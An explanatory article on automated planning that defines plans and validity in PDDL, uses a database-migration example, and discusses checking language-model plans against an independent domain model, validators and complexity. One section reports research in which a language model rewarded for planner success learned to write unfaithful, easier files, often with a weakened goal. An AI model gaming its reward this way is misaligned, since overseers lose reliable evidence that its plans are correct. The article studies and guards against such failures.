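# Checking an AI agent's plans against an independent domain model

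## What a plan, a domain model and a valid plan are

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. Given a description of the present situation and a goal, a planner looks for a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. Some planners are search programs, and others are large language models. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) lists spacecraft control, planetary rovers, logistics and plant control among the applications that pushed the field towards realistic problems.

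Every planner relies on a domain model, an account of what can be true in a setting and what each action requires and changes. If the model is wrong, a plan can look flawless and still fail when somebody carries it out. Checking the plan against a second, independently obtained domain model can expose some of these failures beforehand. This check requires exact definitions of a plan and a valid plan, which we can take from classical planning, the simplest form of planning. Classical planning assumes that the planner starts with a complete description of the initial situation, each action has one predictable outcome, and actions happen one at a time.

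### States, actions and plans

A state is a complete description of how things stand at one moment. Classical planning represents it as a list of facts, each either true or false. Take a company that moves a database from an old server to a new one. Six facts matter:

- `old-exists`: the old server still holds the database
- `old-serving`: the old server answers users' requests
- `writes-on`: users can change the data
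- `new-up`: the new server is running
- `copied`: the new server has the data
- `new-serving`: the new server answers users' requests

Six facts allow 2⁶ = 64 states. In the initial state, `old-exists`, `old-serving` and `writes-on` are true and the other three facts are false. The goal is for `new-serving` and `writes-on` to be true and `old-exists` to be false. A goal is a condition, and eight states satisfy this one because `new-up`, `copied` and `old-serving` can each be true or false.

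An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A precondition can also demand that a fact be false. The company has six actions:

| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| `start-new` | nothing | `new-up` | nothing |
| `pause-writes` | `writes-on` | nothing | `writes-on` |
| `copy` | `new-up`, `old-exists`, not `writes-on` | `copied` | nothing |
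| `switch` | `copied`, `old-serving` | `new-serving` | `old-serving` |
| `resume-writes` | not `writes-on` | `writes-on` | nothing |
| `delete-old` | `new-serving`, `old-exists` | nothing | `old-exists` |

To work out the state after an action, one checks that the action's preconditions hold, removes the facts it makes false and adds the facts it makes true. All other facts stay the same. This last rule is a convention from STRIPS, a problem-solving program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. An earlier system by Green needed special axioms to state every relation that an action leaves unchanged, for instance that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, listed only the changes, in an "add list" and a "delete list", and assumed that all other relations persist. The convention saves a great deal of work, but a modeller who forgets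 an effect unknowingly asserts that the fact in question doesn't change.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give the standard definition of a planning task as a tuple:

Π = (S, A, γ, s₀, G)

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The initial state s₀ is in S, and G is the set of goal states, which does not include s₀. The transition function γ takes a state s and an action a and returns the resulting state γ(s, a). If the preconditions of a do not hold in s, then a is not applicable in s and γ(s, a) is undefined, so γ is a partial function.

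A plan is a finite sequence of actions (a₁, …, aₙ). It is executable if each action aᵢ is applicable in the state sᵢ₋₁, where sᵢ = γ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ). It is valid if it is executable and the final state sₙ belongs to G.

For actions like those in the table, γ has a simple form. Let s be the set of facts that are true in a state. An action a is applicable if s contains every fact that a requires to be true and none that it requires to be false. Then

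γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) and add(a) are the facts that a makes false and true.

A plan can therefore be invalid in two ways. `start-new` followed by `copy` is not executable, because `writes-on` is still true when `copy` is due to run. The sequence `start-new`, `pause-writes`, `copy`, `switch`, `resume-writes` is executable but misses the goal, because it leaves the old database in place. Adding `delete-old` at the end makes it valid.

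No shorter plan works, because the goal requires all six actions. `start-new` and `pause-writes` can swap places, and `resume-writes` can come at any point after `copy`, so there are six valid plans of six steps. Those that pause writes before starting the new server are worse because they lock users out for longer, but the model does not record time, so it does not capture this difference.

### Domain file and problem file

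The standard notation for such tasks is the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL. Its designers separated what holds throughout a setting from what belongs to one problem. A domain file declares the possible facts and the actions. A problem file gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. Here is a domain file for the database, with one of the six actions written out:

```
(define (domain move-database)
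  (:requirements :strips :negative-preconditions)
  (:predicates (old-exists) (old-serving) (writes-on)
               (new-up) (copied) (new-serving))
  (:action copy
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (and (new-up) (old-exists)
                       (not (writes-on)))
    :effect (copied))
  ; the other five actions go here
)
```

And the problem file:

```
(define (problem one-move)
  (:domain move-database)
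  (:init (old-exists) (old-serving) (writes-on))
  (:goal (and (new-serving) (writes-on)
              (not (old-exists)))))
```

In terms of the tuple, the domain file supplies the rules behind γ, and the problem file supplies s₀ and G.

`copy` has no parameters because there is only one old server and one new one. Most PDDL actions have parameters. Fox and Long give a vehicle domain in which a single `drive` action covers any vehicle, any pair of connected locations and any drop in fuel level. Their problem file places a truck in Rome with half a tank and a car in Paris with a full one, and the goal is for them to swap cities. One domain file can serve any number of such problems, so somebody can write and test a checker's rules once and reuse them for every plan in that setting.

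In the original manual, *PDDL*, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) specified that a fact missing from the initial state is false, unless the domain declares otherwise, and that a fact missing from an action's effects does not change. If you deleted `(writes-on)` from the `:init` line above, the file would describe a database that nobody can write to, so `copy` would need no pause. They intended PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they do, and to leave out "advice" on how to search for a plan. A checking program can therefore use the same kind of file as a planner without knowing how the planner searches.

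This notation and the practice of checking plans developed together. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) set the pattern of preconditions and effects in their account of STRIPS. By the 1990s several planning systems had their own formalisms, and in 1998 a committee under Drew McDermott of Yale produced PDDL so that planners could compete on common problems. The committee's software already included a small program for checking solutions. At the third competition, in Toulouse in 2002, the organisers had to judge about 5,000 plans from fourteen planners, and some of the plans had overlapping actions and changing quantities. Fox and Long, who ran the event, regarded automatic validation as essential. *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003) explains that the validator VAL could be written only after the field had agreed on the meaning of the competition's version of PDDL. Plans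 also had to follow a standard format. *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (Long and Fox, 2011) reports that nobody could validate the plans that one entrant, IxTeT, produced for ten problems, because its plan syntax differed from the standard.

### What makes a domain model causal

A domain model describes the effects of actions, whereas many other useful models describe only which facts tend to occur together. A planner that treats one of these other models as a domain model will make mistakes.

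Suppose the company has logs of a hundred earlier migrations, and in every one `copied` was true whenever `new-serving` was. A program trained on these logs could predict `copied` from `new-serving` perfectly. It would still be wrong to conclude that sending users to the new server puts the data there. In the domain model the link has a direction, since `copy` makes `copied` true and `switch` requires it. The association holds in the logs because the engineers always copied the data before switching, and it would fail the first time somebody redirected users to an empty server.

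PDDL supports both kinds of statement. Ghallab and colleagues distinguish axioms, which relate facts within one situation, from action definitions, which relate one situation to the next. In the blocks world, a toy setting with blocks stacked on a table, an axiom derives which blocks are above which from what rests directly on what. An action may not list "above" among its effects, and can change that relation only by changing what rests on what.

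The effects listed for an action in a domain file are thus a causal prediction that if an agent carries out the action when its preconditions hold, those facts will change and no others will. The prediction can be wrong, because a modeller, or a program that learns a world model from data, can list as an effect something that merely accompanies the action.

### Valid under which model

The definition of validity refers to γ, and γ comes from a model, so a plan is valid only with respect to a particular model. The planner's model is the one the planner uses to choose its actions. The independent model is obtained separately and used to check the plan. The world is what actually happens on the servers, whatever either model contains.

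One of the six valid plans for the database could lose data on real servers because it resumes writes early: `start-new`, `pause-writes`, `copy`, `resume-writes`, `switch`, `delete-old`. Between `resume-writes` and `switch`, users change the database on the old server. Those changes never reach the new server, and `delete-old` destroys the only record of them. The plan is still valid under the table's rules because the table lists no effect of `resume-writes` on `copied`, so `copied` stays true.

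A more careful modeller could give `resume-writes` a conditional effect, which PDDL permits, so that `copied` becomes false if `old-serving` holds. Under that model, `switch` is no longer applicable at the fifth step, so the plan is not executable, while the plans that resume writes after the switch remain valid. The same sequence of actions is valid under one model and invalid under the other, and the logic is sound in both cases. Which model is correct depends on how the servers behave.

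Nilsson and Fikes distinguished the model from the world in 1970. Their planner applies an "operator" to a description of the world, and the robot moves only when a separate routine runs. Fox and Long note that the models a validator uses to check plans are also abstractions. So a verdict of "valid" under an independent model is evidence about the world to the extent that the model is right about what the plan depends on. The model may simplify or omit everything else.

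### When the planner is a language model

A classical planner reads its domain model from a file. Anyone can open the file, and two runs on it use the same rules. A language model that plans from an ordinary request has only an implicit domain model. Whatever it has learned about databases and servers is stored in its weights, and an observer has to infer it from the plans the model produces.

Putting a PDDL file in a language model's prompt helps it plan, but does not make it use that file as its domain model. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave several language models the full PDDL text of 360 tasks, then replaced every name of an action, fact or object with a random string. The rules stayed the same, and so did the results of classical planners, because they do not use the meaning of names. After the renaming, GPT-5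 solved 152 tasks, down from 205, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 93, down from 157. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 245 to 231, close to the 234 solved by the best classical planner in the comparison.

The drop suggests that the language models had been relying partly on the ordinary meanings of words, alongside the written rules. It does not prove that they were using different rules. Random names may just be harder to keep track of, and on the renamed tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro did use substantially more reasoning tokens, the units of text in which it works towards an answer.

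The implicit model may also differ between calls. A language model's output is usually partly random and depends on the whole prompt, so a rewording or a longer conversation can yield a plan that assumes different rules. For example, one call may produce a plan that pauses writes before copying, while the next produces one that copies straight away. The formal definition in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues allows for this variation, since their offline planner maps a task description to a plan "possibly at random".

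A reviewer can compare a classical planner's model with the independent one line by line, because both are written in files. With a language model, the reviewer has only the plan, and perhaps an explanation that may not match the computation behind it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues designed their experiments around this limitation. They describe the task to the language model in prose, including each action's requirements and effects, without showing it the PDDL model. They then use the PDDL model to check whether every action is applicable and whether the final state satisfies the goal. This check needs only the actions in the plan, so the experimenters do not have to know which rules the language model was following.

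## Why a planner cannot find the errors in its own model

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues checked plans against a PDDL model that the language models had not written. If they had instead had each language model write its own rules for the task and tested its plans against those, any language model that followed its own rules would have passed, however wrong the rules were.

### What a check against the same model can show

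Write V(π, M) = 1 if the plan π is valid under the model M, and 0 if it is not. Let P be the planner's model. A planner is sound if it returns only plans with V(π, P) = 1. If somebody then runs a validator on such a plan with P as its model, the validator computes V(π, P) a second time. The result is 1 when P describes the domain correctly, and it is also 1 when P leaves out half of what matters:

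Pr(V(π, P) = 1 | P is right) = Pr(V(π, P) = 1 | P is wrong) = 1

An observation that is equally likely under two hypotheses gives no reason to favour either. The company should therefore be as confident in P after the check as it was before.

A check against an independent model Q can give a different result. If V(π, Q) = 0, then P and Q differ about something that the plan depends on, and at least one of them is wrong there. The value of the check depends on how many bad plans and how many good plans it refuses. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of every 100 plans from the planner are bad because of errors in P, and that a check with Q refuses 70% of the bad plans and 5% of the good ones. It refuses 14 bad plans and 4 good ones, so 78% of the refused plans are bad. It accepts 6 bad plans and 76 good ones, so 7% of the accepted plans are bad. A check with P accepts all 100 plans, of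 which 20% are bad.

The argument assumes a sound planner, but search programs can have bugs, and language models often misapply rules they have been given. If a language model has the correct table of six database actions in its prompt and still copies before pausing writes, it has made a reasoning error. A validator with the same table will catch that error, so the check is worth running, above all when the planner is a language model. (Experimenters have separately measured how well language models catch such errors in their own plans.) The same check will not catch a model error, which is a difference between the domain model and the real domain.

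It is easy to build a checker that only looks independent. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023) describes a setup in which a language model supplies a PDDL model, which the validator VAL uses to send corrections to a language model that plans. VAL is a very different program from a language model, and it will catch steps that break the written rules. But if the same language model does both jobs, any false belief it has about the domain can enter both the PDDL file and the plan. The procedure also lets people correct the extracted PDDL, which does bring in outside knowledge.

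### A missing condition in the database example

Suppose the planner's model for the database migration lacks one condition: its `copy` action requires `new-up` and `old-exists`, but does not require writes to be off. The planner returns this plan:

`start-new`, `copy`, `switch`, `delete-old`

Every step is applicable under the planner's model. At the end, `new-serving` and `writes-on` are true and `old-exists` is false, so the plan reaches the goal. A validator with the same model accepts the plan, but one with the independent model (here, the full table) stops at step 2 because writes are still on. On real servers, the company would lose any changes that users made between the start of the copy and the switch.

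The faulty plan has four steps, and every correct plan has six. Dropping a precondition from a model keeps every valid plan valid and makes some invalid plans valid too. The shortest plan under the faulty model is therefore never longer than the shortest plan under the right one, and it is often shorter, because satisfying a condition usually takes extra steps. A planner that minimises length always returns the faulty plan here, although the correct plans are also valid under its model and a planner that picked a valid plan at random might return one of them.

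The disagreement at step 2 does not show which model is right, so somebody has to look up how the copying tool works. Some tools keep sending later changes to the new server until the switch. With such a tool, the pause is unnecessary, the four-step plan is fine, and the independent model has produced a false reject.

Errors that make a model too strict can leave the planner with no plan. Suppose the planner's model wrongly says that the new server can start only when the old one is no longer answering users. Then `start-new` has to wait for `switch`, `switch` for `copy`, and `copy` for `start-new`, so the planner finds no plan. An engineer who knows that other companies move databases every day will suspect the model, even without a second one to check it against. A milder error may leave some plans available but rule out a better one.

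### An omission that both models share

Suppose the company also has a billing job that reads the old server every night, and neither model includes it. One of the careful plans, `start-new`, `pause-writes`, `copy`, `switch`, `resume-writes`, `delete-old`, is valid under both the planner's model and the independent one, but the billing job fails that night because the old server is gone.

A complete model would contain a fact stating where the billing job reads from, an action for moving the job, and an extra condition on `delete-old`. Neither modeller thought of the job, so the two models agree, and even a better validator would return the same result. The company could find the problem by checking the old server's connection log or asking the accounts department. How often two models share an omission depends on where each came from.

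### Which check catches which error

The planner's model can also contain the wrong starting facts or the wrong goal. For each main type of error, the table gives an example from the database migration and shows what can catch it.

| Error | Example | Planner's own model | Independent model | Observation | A person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | `copy` lacks the condition that writes be off | No | Yes, if it lists the condition | Only if somebody compares the data, since the copy command may report no error | Yes, if they know the copying tool |
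| Missing effect | `resume-writes` lacks the effect that the copy goes out of date | No | Yes, if it lists the effect and a later step or the goal depends on it | Yes, if somebody compares the two servers after that step | Yes, if they think of it |
| Wrong initial state | The problem file says that writes are already off | No | Only if the checker gets the initial state from another source | Yes, by querying the server before the plan starts | Sometimes, though their knowledge may be out of date |
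| Wrong goal | The goal omits `writes-on` | No | Only if somebody wrote out the goal separately | No | Yes, the person who asked for the migration |

An independent domain file does not help catch the last two errors if the validator takes its problem file from the planner. If the goal omits `writes-on`, the shortest plan is `start-new`, `pause-writes`, `copy`, `switch`, `delete-old`. Every rule used to build this plan is correct, but the plan leaves users on a new server where they cannot change anything. If the initial state wrongly lists writes as off, the planner skips `pause-writes`, and a validator with a perfect domain file but the same initial state accepts the plan.

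Such errors seem to be common when language models write the files. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) had language models write both PDDL files from English descriptions. They took random samples of 20 failures and sorted the errors by hand. On the blocks world with everyday wording, 18 of the 20 failures of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an error in the problem file, often a wrong fact in the initial state or the goal, and only 2 had an error in the domain file. On Logistics, a harder domain in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, 19 had an error in the problem file, 17 had a wrong precondition and 9 had a wrong effect. The samples include failures in which the planner found no plan, so they do not show how common these errors are among plans that would reach a checker.

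### Plans found and plans correct

The same experiments measure how much validity under a planner's own model can differ from validity under the correct model. The language model writes a domain file and a problem file, and a classical planner searches for a plan that is valid under them. VAL then checks that plan against the benchmark's own PDDL files, which the language model has never seen. Those files define the benchmark's domain, so VAL's verdict is correct by construction.

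Huang and Zhang report both counts for sets of 100 problems. With everyday wording, four of the models scored as follows:

| Language model | Blocks world: plans found | Blocks world: plans correct | Logistics: plans found | Logistics: plans correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 81 | 51 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 79 | 68 | 43 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 64 | 60 | 20 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 3 | 13 | 0 |

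All 51 Logistics plans made from the files DeepSeek-R1 generated were valid under those files, but 42 were wrong. In the blocks world, for the stronger models, the number of plans that were valid under the generated files was close to the number that were correct, so checking against those files would rarely have misled anyone. However, the person running the check cannot tell from its results whether the plans it passes are mostly right or mostly wrong.

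The wording of the descriptions made a large difference. When Huang and Zhang gave DeepSeek-R1 a Logistics description that spelled out more of the rules, the planner found 73 plans, all correct. With the less explicit description, it found 51 plans, of which 9 were correct. Everyday descriptions leave out what any reader would supply, for instance that a hand holding a block is no longer empty. If the generated `pick-up` action lacks that effect, the planner can pick up a second block with the same hand. These language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably make fewer such errors, but the planner's own result would still not reveal those that remain.

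A PDDL file without syntax errors can still have errors of meaning. *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation* (Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang, 2025) compared several ways of getting mid-sized open models to write PDDL. One method restricted a model's output to text that fitted PDDL's grammar. On the blocks world, this removed every syntax error, but 98% of the resulting files still had errors of meaning. Adding an explanation of PDDL to the prompt of another model, Qwen-3 32B, raised the share of correct plans from 7% to 23% on the blocks world but lowered it from 57% to 54% on Logistics.

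Feedback with no outside knowledge of the domain can still lead to more correct plans, by helping the language model repair files that the planner could not read. On Logistics, Kagitha and colleagues let the model revise its files using only the planner's error messages about syntax, and it did as well as when it also received VAL's verdicts against the correct files. These messages identified syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, rather than false claims about trucks or aeroplanes. On the blocks world, the model did better when it also received VAL's verdicts.

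### Checking in both directions

*SPAR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar design to drones. Its data set has 30 domains, such as delivery, inspection and watering plants, with nine problems in each. A language model writes the domain file one action at a time, from prose that may leave out some of an action's conditions. A syntax checker returns errors to the model for correction, and the researchers fixed by hand any that remained after several attempts. With the best method, a classical planner found plans for 257 of the 270 problems (95.19%). The researchers warn that this shows only that the planner can work with the generated rules, and that a robot may still be unable to carry out the plan.

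They therefore ran two further tests. In the forward test, VAL runs the plan from the generated domain in the reference domain. A failure means that the generated rules allow something the reference rules forbid. In the reverse test, the plan from the reference domain has to run in the generated domain, and a failure means that the generated rules forbid something the reference rules allow. Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues had already used both tests in *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (2024) to decide whether two domains are "heuristically" equivalent. The equivalence is only heuristic because two domains can agree on every plan in the sample and still differ on a plan outside it.

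The faulty database model shows why the forward test is needed. The model would pass the reverse test, because dropping a precondition never invalidates a plan, so the six-step plans still run under its rules. The forward test checks the four-step plan against the reference model, where the plan fails at `copy`.

In SPAR, pass rates were consistently higher in the reverse test than in the forward test. One would expect this if language models forget conditions more often than they invent them. Problems for which no plan was generated could also account for part of the difference, since they have no plan to run in the forward test. Huang and colleagues also found that prompting the language model to reason step by step about objects, preconditions and effects raised the share of problems solved but slightly lowered the pass rates in both tests. A developer who looked only at the share of problems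 solved would have counted the new prompt as an improvement.

The gap can widen further if developers train a language model on the planner's verdict. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, point out that a planner's success is relative to the files that the language model wrote, and the language model can make those files easier. They compared LLM+P, a method that relies on prompting alone, with reinforcement learning that rewarded a language model whenever the planner solved its files. "Faithful" files are solvable and also match the reference task:

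| Method | Solved | Solved and faithful | Unfaithful share of solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P | 35.5% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| Training on the planner's success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |

On average across four domains, the language model solved more tasks after training, but fewer of its results were faithful. The most common fault, a weakened goal, accounted for 38.4% of its unfaithful files. The share of faithful results fell from 75% to 51% on the blocks world and from 26% to 9% on a version with obscured names, but rose from 12% to 22% on Logistics and from 0% to 20% on Gripper. Training on the planner's success can therefore still teach a language model something useful in domains where it starts out very weak.

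### Repeated calls to one language model

A language model may assume different rules from one call to the next, so one could ask it for five plans and treat any disagreement between them as a warning. This provides part of the benefit of a second model. If one plan pauses writes and the others do not, the rules behind them differ, and someone can investigate.

How much repetition catches depends on how regular the error is. Suppose a language model omits the pause in 20% of its calls, independently each time. Five calls will then disagree about the pause 67% of the time, and a majority vote will be right 94% of the time. If the model omits the pause in 90% of its calls, all five omit it 59% of the time, and a majority vote is wrong 99% of the time. If it makes an error in every call, the calls never disagree about it. Repetition is therefore a fair test for occasional slips but a poor one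 for the consistent misconceptions that an independent domain model is supposed to find. Repeated calls also will not reveal the billing job if neither the prompt nor the training data mentions it.

Kagitha and colleagues had the language model write N versions of the files and counted a problem as solved if any version gave a correct plan, a measure called pass@N. This roughly doubled the success rate on the blocks world. But they used VAL and the correct domain files to recognise the right version. In deployment, somebody would have to choose among the versions without those files.

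Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence for a check by the same language model. Their full method trains one language model to write, repair and score PDDL files. Among files that the planner could solve, the scores separated faithful from unfaithful ones fairly well, with a random faithful file scoring higher than a random unfaithful one about 89% of the time. With this method, the planner solved 70.8% of the tasks, and 66.3% of all tasks were both solved and faithful, a much smaller gap than in the comparison above.

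This language model does find model errors in its own files, because the scoring step compares them with the original task description, which was not derived from them. The step can therefore detect when the files omit a condition that the description states. A condition missing from both would go undetected, as the billing job would.

The theoretical guarantee behind the score is weaker than the measured results. Zhang and colleagues trained the score to predict whether the planner would succeed. They prove that its average distance from true correctness is at most ε + δ, where ε is the rate at which the planner's success and true correctness disagree, and δ is the error in predicting the planner's success. On the everyday Logistics descriptions, the planner used DeepSeek-R1's files to find plans that VAL rejected in 42 cases out of 100, so ε would be at least 0.42 and the bound would be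 very loose. Measuring ε in a new domain also requires a reference for what is correct, which the company lacks.

### Planning with gaps marked in the model

A planner can also represent doubts about its own model. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let a modeller mark "possible" preconditions and effects, each with a probability of being real. If there are K such marks, there are 2ᴷ complete models that could be the true one, called completions. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the completions in which it reaches the goal:

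R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), summed over every completion Dᵢ in which π succeeds

In the database example, suppose the modeller marks two doubts: `copy` might require writes to be off, and `resume-writes` might make the copy out of date. If each has a probability of ½, the model has four equally likely completions.

| Plan | Completions in which it succeeds | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| `start-new`, `copy`, `switch`, `delete-old` | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
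| `start-new`, `pause-writes`, `copy`, `resume-writes`, `switch`, `delete-old` | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| `start-new`, `pause-writes`, `copy`, `switch`, `resume-writes`, `delete-old` | 4 of 4 | 1 |

A planner that must reach a robustness of 0.9 returns the last plan. The planner thus avoids both the missing pause and the early resumption of writes without using a second model, and without anyone finding out whether the doubts were justified.

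Safer plans usually need more steps. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of Logistics in which robots from five manufacturers load heavy containers, and there is a 70% chance that any given manufacturer's robots can't load them. When the required robustness rose from 0.3 to 0.4, the plan grew from 48 actions to 66, because more robots had to travel to the containers, and the search time rose from 246 seconds to 551. No plan could have reached 0.9, because even robots from all five manufacturers together succeed with a probability of only 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83.

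According to *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020), most approaches to planning with incomplete models assume that plans succeed under the most optimistic conditions. Under that assumption, a doubtful precondition does not count against a plan, so the four-step migration passes. Nguyen and colleagues also call a plan valid if it works in at least one completion of the model, but they introduced robustness because this standard is weak.

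Robustness handles only the doubts that somebody has written down. The formal definition guarantees that the real domain is one of the completions, but in practice this is an assumption about the modeller. If the modeller never doubted `copy`, it has no mark, and the four-step plan has a robustness of 1. Candidate models can come from evidence instead of a modeller's doubts. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) uses examples to build a weighted set of candidate models, then looks for the plan most likely to reach the goal across the set. The examples supply information from outside the planner's model, as an independent model would.

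In the formalism of Nguyen and colleagues, a possible precondition must be a fact that the model already contains. Neither database model has a fact about billing, so a modeller cannot mark `delete-old` as possibly having a billing precondition until somebody has thought of the billing job.

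## How a validator checks a plan, step by step

A validator takes a domain file, a problem file and a plan, and works through the plan in order while keeping track of one state. When actions happen one at a time, as in the database migration, the procedure is short:

1. Read the three files and check that they are well formed. Every action in the plan must exist in the domain file, and its arguments must have the right types. A plan that tries to drive a city to a truck fails here.
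2. Set the current state to the initial state in the problem file.
3. Take the next action in the plan and substitute its arguments for the parameters in the domain file. A general `drive` action becomes, for example, the action of driving one particular truck from Rome to Paris.
4. Test whether the current state satisfies the action's preconditions. If it does not, stop and report that the plan is invalid.
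5. Remove the facts that the action makes false, then add the facts that it makes true. If the plan has more actions, go back to step 3.
6. Test whether the final state satisfies the goal. If it does, the plan is valid.

The order within step 5 matters when an action removes and adds the same fact. If a domain file allows a truck to drive from Rome to Rome, the action removes the fact that the truck is in Rome and also adds it. Removing first leaves the truck in Rome, whereas adding first would leave it nowhere. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) defines an action's effects with removal first.

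Step 3 involves only the actions in the plan. With 10 vehicles and 50 cities, a `drive` action that takes a vehicle, a starting point and a destination can be filled in 25,000 ways, but a 20-step plan uses at most 20 of them. According to *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025), writing out every possible action can become a bottleneck on large tasks, which is why VAL, the standard validator for classical planning, works directly with the general actions.

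### Facts that the state does not list

In PDDL, any fact missing from a state's description is false. Planning researchers call this rule the closed-world assumption, and a validator applies it to every state that the plan passes through.

Abdulaziz and Lammich prove that the assumption makes no difference to conditions that contain no negation, implication or equality. For example, `switch` requires `copied`, so it fails if the state does not list `copied`, whether the data is known to be missing or nobody has checked.

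Conditions with a "not" are risky, such as the condition of `copy` that writes not be on. If whoever wrote the problem file did not know whether users could change the data, and so left out `writes-on`, the validator would allow `copy`. A cautious modeller can add a fact `writes-off`, make `copy` require it, and have `pause-writes` add it and `resume-writes` remove it. The validator will then reject `copy` if the problem file leaves out `writes-off` and no earlier step has added it.

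### The database plan, state by state

The table below traces one of the correct six-step plans, using the original six facts. The initial state is `old-exists`, `old-serving`, `writes-on`.

| Step | Action | Preconditions tested | Removed | Added | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `start-new` | none | nothing | `new-up` | `old-exists`, `old-serving`, `writes-on`, `new-up` |
| 2 | `pause-writes` | `writes-on` | `writes-on` | nothing | `old-exists`, `old-serving`, `new-up` |
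| 3 | `copy` | `new-up`, `old-exists`, not `writes-on` | nothing | `copied` | `old-exists`, `old-serving`, `new-up`, `copied` |
| 4 | `switch` | `copied`, `old-serving` | `old-serving` | `new-serving` | `old-exists`, `new-up`, `copied`, `new-serving` |
| 5 | `resume-writes` | not `writes-on` | nothing | `writes-on` | `old-exists`, `new-up`, `copied`, `new-serving`, `writes-on` |
| 6 | `delete-old` | `new-serving`, `old-exists` | `old-exists` | nothing | `new-up`, `copied`, `new-serving`, `writes-on` |

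Each action's preconditions hold when the validator reaches that action. The final state contains `new-serving` and `writes-on` but not `old-exists`, so it satisfies the goal and the plan is valid.

### What checking costs

The trace took nine precondition tests, seven state changes and three goal tests. A plan with twice as many similar steps would take about twice as long, because the validator goes through the plan only once. *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024) places the task in the class P, meaning that the time grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. This also holds for domain files with parameters, since matching arguments to parameters is quick.

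Finding a plan is much harder than checking one. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. A problem is in PSPACE if a program can solve it using memory that grows at most polynomially with the input, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them.

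Bylander's argument shows why the memory can stay small while the time does not. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them, so even writing it down could take exponential space. A program can instead decide whether a plan of at most N steps leads from state S₁ to state S₂ without writing the plan down. It picks a midpoint S₃ and checks whether S₃ can be reached from S₁, and S₂ from S₃, in at most N/2 steps each. It splits each half in the same way until only single steps remain. The program has to store only one midpoint for each level of splitting, or six for the 64 states of the database example. But it may have to try every state as the midpoint at every level, which can take a long time.

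The problem remains PSPACE-complete when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Researchers are still working on simpler actions. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS1 1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) study actions with one precondition and one effect, for which planning is known to be at least NP-hard.

A validator does not check whether a shorter plan exists. Lin and colleagues show that confirming a given plan is the shortest is coNP-complete. Producing a shorter plan refutes the claim, but there is no known quick way to confirm it.

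Checking also becomes harder if a plan has to follow a prescribed procedure. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the modeller writes methods that break large tasks into smaller ones. A plan is a solution only if it can be executed and results from breaking down the initial task by these methods. The company might require every migration to consist of a preparation task, a transfer task and a retirement task, each with several permitted methods. The validator has to find which task and method account for each step of the plan, and the number of possible assignments can grow very fast.

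Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, proved this problem NP-complete, even if the steps arrive in an order known to be executable. Their proof translates vertex cover, another NP-complete problem, into plan verification. Vertex cover asks whether a limited number of points in a network can touch every link. But if every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order, the methods work like the rules of a context-free grammar, and checking a plan is like parsing a sentence, which takes polynomial time. An organisation that wants software to check plans against its procedures therefore has a good reason to fix the order of the tasks.

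These results for HTN plans assume somebody has already written out every concrete task and method. For methods with parameters, Lauer and colleagues show that verification is PSPACE-complete if every method produces at least one task. If some methods produce none, they show it is EXPTIME-complete, which is thought to be harder.

### Actions that take time

The first public version of VAL, offered for the 2002 planning competition (ICAPS, *Syntax checker and Plan Validator*), checked actions with durations but not continuous change. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe in *VAL* how they added support for continuous change.

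Suppose copying the database takes 40 minutes. The modeller can make `copy` a durative action, meaning one that takes time. Its three preconditions must hold at the start, and `copied` becomes true at the end. Writes must stay off for as long as the action runs, and a condition like this is called an invariant.

VAL splits a durative action into two instantaneous ones, one for the start and one for the end, and places checks of the invariant between them. Here is a faulty plan after the split:

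| Minute | What happens | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `start-new` | nothing to check |
| 5 | `pause-writes` | `writes-on` holds |
| 10 | `copy` starts | all three preconditions hold |
| 30 | `resume-writes` | its precondition holds, but afterwards the invariant of `copy` fails |
| 50 | `copy` ends | not reached |

With instantaneous actions, nobody could even express this fault, because `resume-writes` would come either before the copy or after it.

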